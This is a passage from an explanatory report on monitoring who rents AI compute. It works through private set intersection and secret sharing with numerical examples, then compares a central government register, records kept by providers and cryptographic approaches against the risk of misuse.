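2. The agency disguises its own list and sends it to the provider, which disguises each entry again and returns the list in the same order.
3. The agency looks for identical numbers in the two doubly disguised lists.

If the provider has 400 customers and the agency has 900 suspects, two of whom are customers, the agency learns those two names and how many customers the provider has. The provider learns how many suspects the agency has but not who they are. The agency can then use a subpoena or court order to get those two customers' files.

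The computing is the easy part. In 2019, Google published software that compares lists in this way, which it had used to help advertisers measure whether people who saw an advert later bought something. Chrome and Edge use related methods to check saved passwords against billions of stolen ones. A chip provider's customer list would be much smaller, with perhaps a few thousand customers.

Making sure that both sides submit honest lists is harder. An agency could learn most of a provider's customers by entering every company in Singapore as a suspect, so an independent reviewer would have to approve the agency's list or limit its length. A provider could leave out a valuable customer. The method also finds only exact matches, so it would miss a suspect's shell company that had a new registration number. Providers don't need the method for BIS's Entity List, because they can search that public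 list themselves.

Egan and Heim mention private set intersection mainly as a way for competing providers to find customers who have split their work across providers. American antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. Officials have said that well-designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to cause antitrust problems, and Egan and Heim want similar guidance for compute providers. The results could still be commercially sensitive, since a provider learns from each match that its customer also rents from a rival.

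### Adding up a customer's chips across three providers

Suppose a Chinese-owned customer rents 5 million TPP from provider A, 4 million from B and 6 million from C. The total of 15 million is above BIS's threshold, but each provider supplies at most half the threshold amount. Using secret sharing, the three providers can add up the customer's use without showing each other their figures.

Each provider splits its figure into three numbers, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two providers. The providers work in millions of TPP and keep only the last two digits of any sum. Provider A, whose figure is 5, picks 62 and 71 at random, then picks 72 because 62 + 71 + 72 = 205, which ends in 05. Each of A's numbers looks random by itself, so B can't work out A's figure from the 71 it receives.

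| Figure (million TPP) | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 5 | 62 | 71 | 72 |
| B's 4 | 18 | 47 | 39 |
| C's 6 | 85 | 9 | 12 |
| Column total, last two digits | 65 | 27 | 23 |

If the providers announced their column totals, anyone could add them (65 + 27 + 23 = 115) and keep the last two digits, which give the customer's total of 15 million TPP. Provider A would then know that B and C together supply 10 million.

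The providers can reveal only whether the total exceeds 12 million by keeping the column totals secret and using them in a joint comparison. In binary, 15 is 1111 and 12 is 1100. Reading from the left, the numbers first differ in the third digit, where 15 has a 1 and 12 has a 0, so 15 is larger. The providers can convert the hidden total into binary and compare it with 12 million in the same way, while every digit remains split into shares. They exchange more random-looking numbers to do this and reconstruct only the final answer. Here the answer is "yes", and nobody learns whether the total was 13 million or 50 million.

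The answer does reveal a little, since A knows it supplies 5 million itself and can work out that the others supply more than 7 million. If the providers repeated the comparison with thresholds of 14, 15 and 16 million, they could find the exact total, so they would have to fix the threshold in advance and limit how often they ran the check. The protocol must also stay secure if two providers work together against the third. That level of security is possible but takes more computation.

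The providers can include every customer without revealing who rents from whom. Each would enter a figure for every company on a shared, numbered list, with a zero for companies that aren't its customers. But a customer must have the same number at every provider, so the calculation would still miss one that rented through subsidiaries with no known common parent. Credentials that hide a customer's identity completely would cause the same problem, so credentials would need to include a number that stays the same across providers.

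A provider can also lie. If C entered zero, the total would be 9 million and the answer would be "no". Auditors could compare a sample of the figures with contracts, and signed reports generated by the chips could eventually make it harder to understate a cluster's size. The result also depends on timing. If the customer rented from A in January, B in February and C in March, it would never have more than 6 million TPP at once, but it could still do a lot of training over the three months.

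Secret sharing has been used in practice since at least January 2008, when Danish farmers and a sugar company used it to set the price of contracts for growing sugar beet without revealing each farmer's bid. In 2017, more than 100 employers in the Boston area used it to measure the pay gap between men and women without disclosing their payrolls. Adding up a few providers' rentals would be no more complicated than these calculations. Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that compute providers share information in a privacy-preserving way to detect training runs split among them, but there is no public sign that providers have done so.

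The November rule gives providers little reason to start such checks. As Morrison Foerster describes the threshold, the rule doesn't add up use across unlinked providers, so the customer's 15 million TPP at three separate sites wouldn't trigger the licence requirement. Before a "yes" from the check could have any direct legal effect, BIS would have to change the rule and decide which of the three providers needed the licence.

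### A register, provider-held records or cryptography

Governments could monitor access through a central register, records that stay with providers, or a cryptographic scheme. The table compares the three, assuming each covers only customers above some minimum size.

| | Central government register | Provider-held records | Cryptographic scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Officials can search all customers and would find the 15 million TPP total | Each provider sees only its own customers, so all three would miss the total | Providers would find the total, but can't answer questions that nobody planned for |
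| Privacy | Officials, or a hacker, can see every large customer | Officials see only the files they request, and a theft exposes one provider's customers | Participants learn little beyond the agreed answers, but providers still hold their own files |
| Cost | Government pays for a secure database, and providers send regular updates | Lowest to set up, but investigators have to approach providers one by one | Little computing, but a lot of work on common identifiers, software audits and legal agreements |
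| Trust needed between countries | High, because other countries must trust the one that runs the register not to misuse it | Moderate, because each country relies on the others' providers to keep honest records and answer requests | Lower for confidentiality, but countries still have to trust the figures others enter |

Checking ownership costs about the same in all three, because someone has to read the papers and ask questions. If a thorough investigation costs $20,000, as assumed earlier, three providers that each investigated the same customer would spend $60,000 in total. A credential that all three providers accepted would cut this to about $20,000, and companies may care more about that saving than about the privacy. However, one careless issuer could then mislead all three providers.

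A register's main advantage is flexibility. If investigators discovered a new kind of shell company, they could search old entries for others like it. In a cryptographic scheme, the participants would first have to agree on a new calculation, which makes the scheme harder to misuse but also slow to adapt.

Heim and colleagues warn that governments would have strong incentives to misuse any access they gained through oversight of compute providers. They cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist state intelligence work, and American surveillance orders that covered more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. A shared register that included both China and the United States therefore seems very unlikely. They suggest that, among allies, a provider could report to the customer's own government, which would then exchange some information with the United States. In the hypothetical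 lease, the Malaysian provider would report to Singapore, whose officials could question the tenant and tell BIS only what it needed to apply its rule.

Cryptography could make such exchanges easier, but governments can also use privacy technology to justify collecting data they wouldn't otherwise have asked for. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cautions that some ways of verifying how companies use AI chips could enable far-reaching monitoring and control. It suggests designing systems that limit a regulator's powers, for example by sending data only when a company volunteers to prove something. A company with a good reason to prove who owns it, such as a start-up that a provider has wrongly flagged, might welcome that. A user trying to stay hidden would decline, so providers would still have to decide how much computing power to rent to customers that prove nothing.
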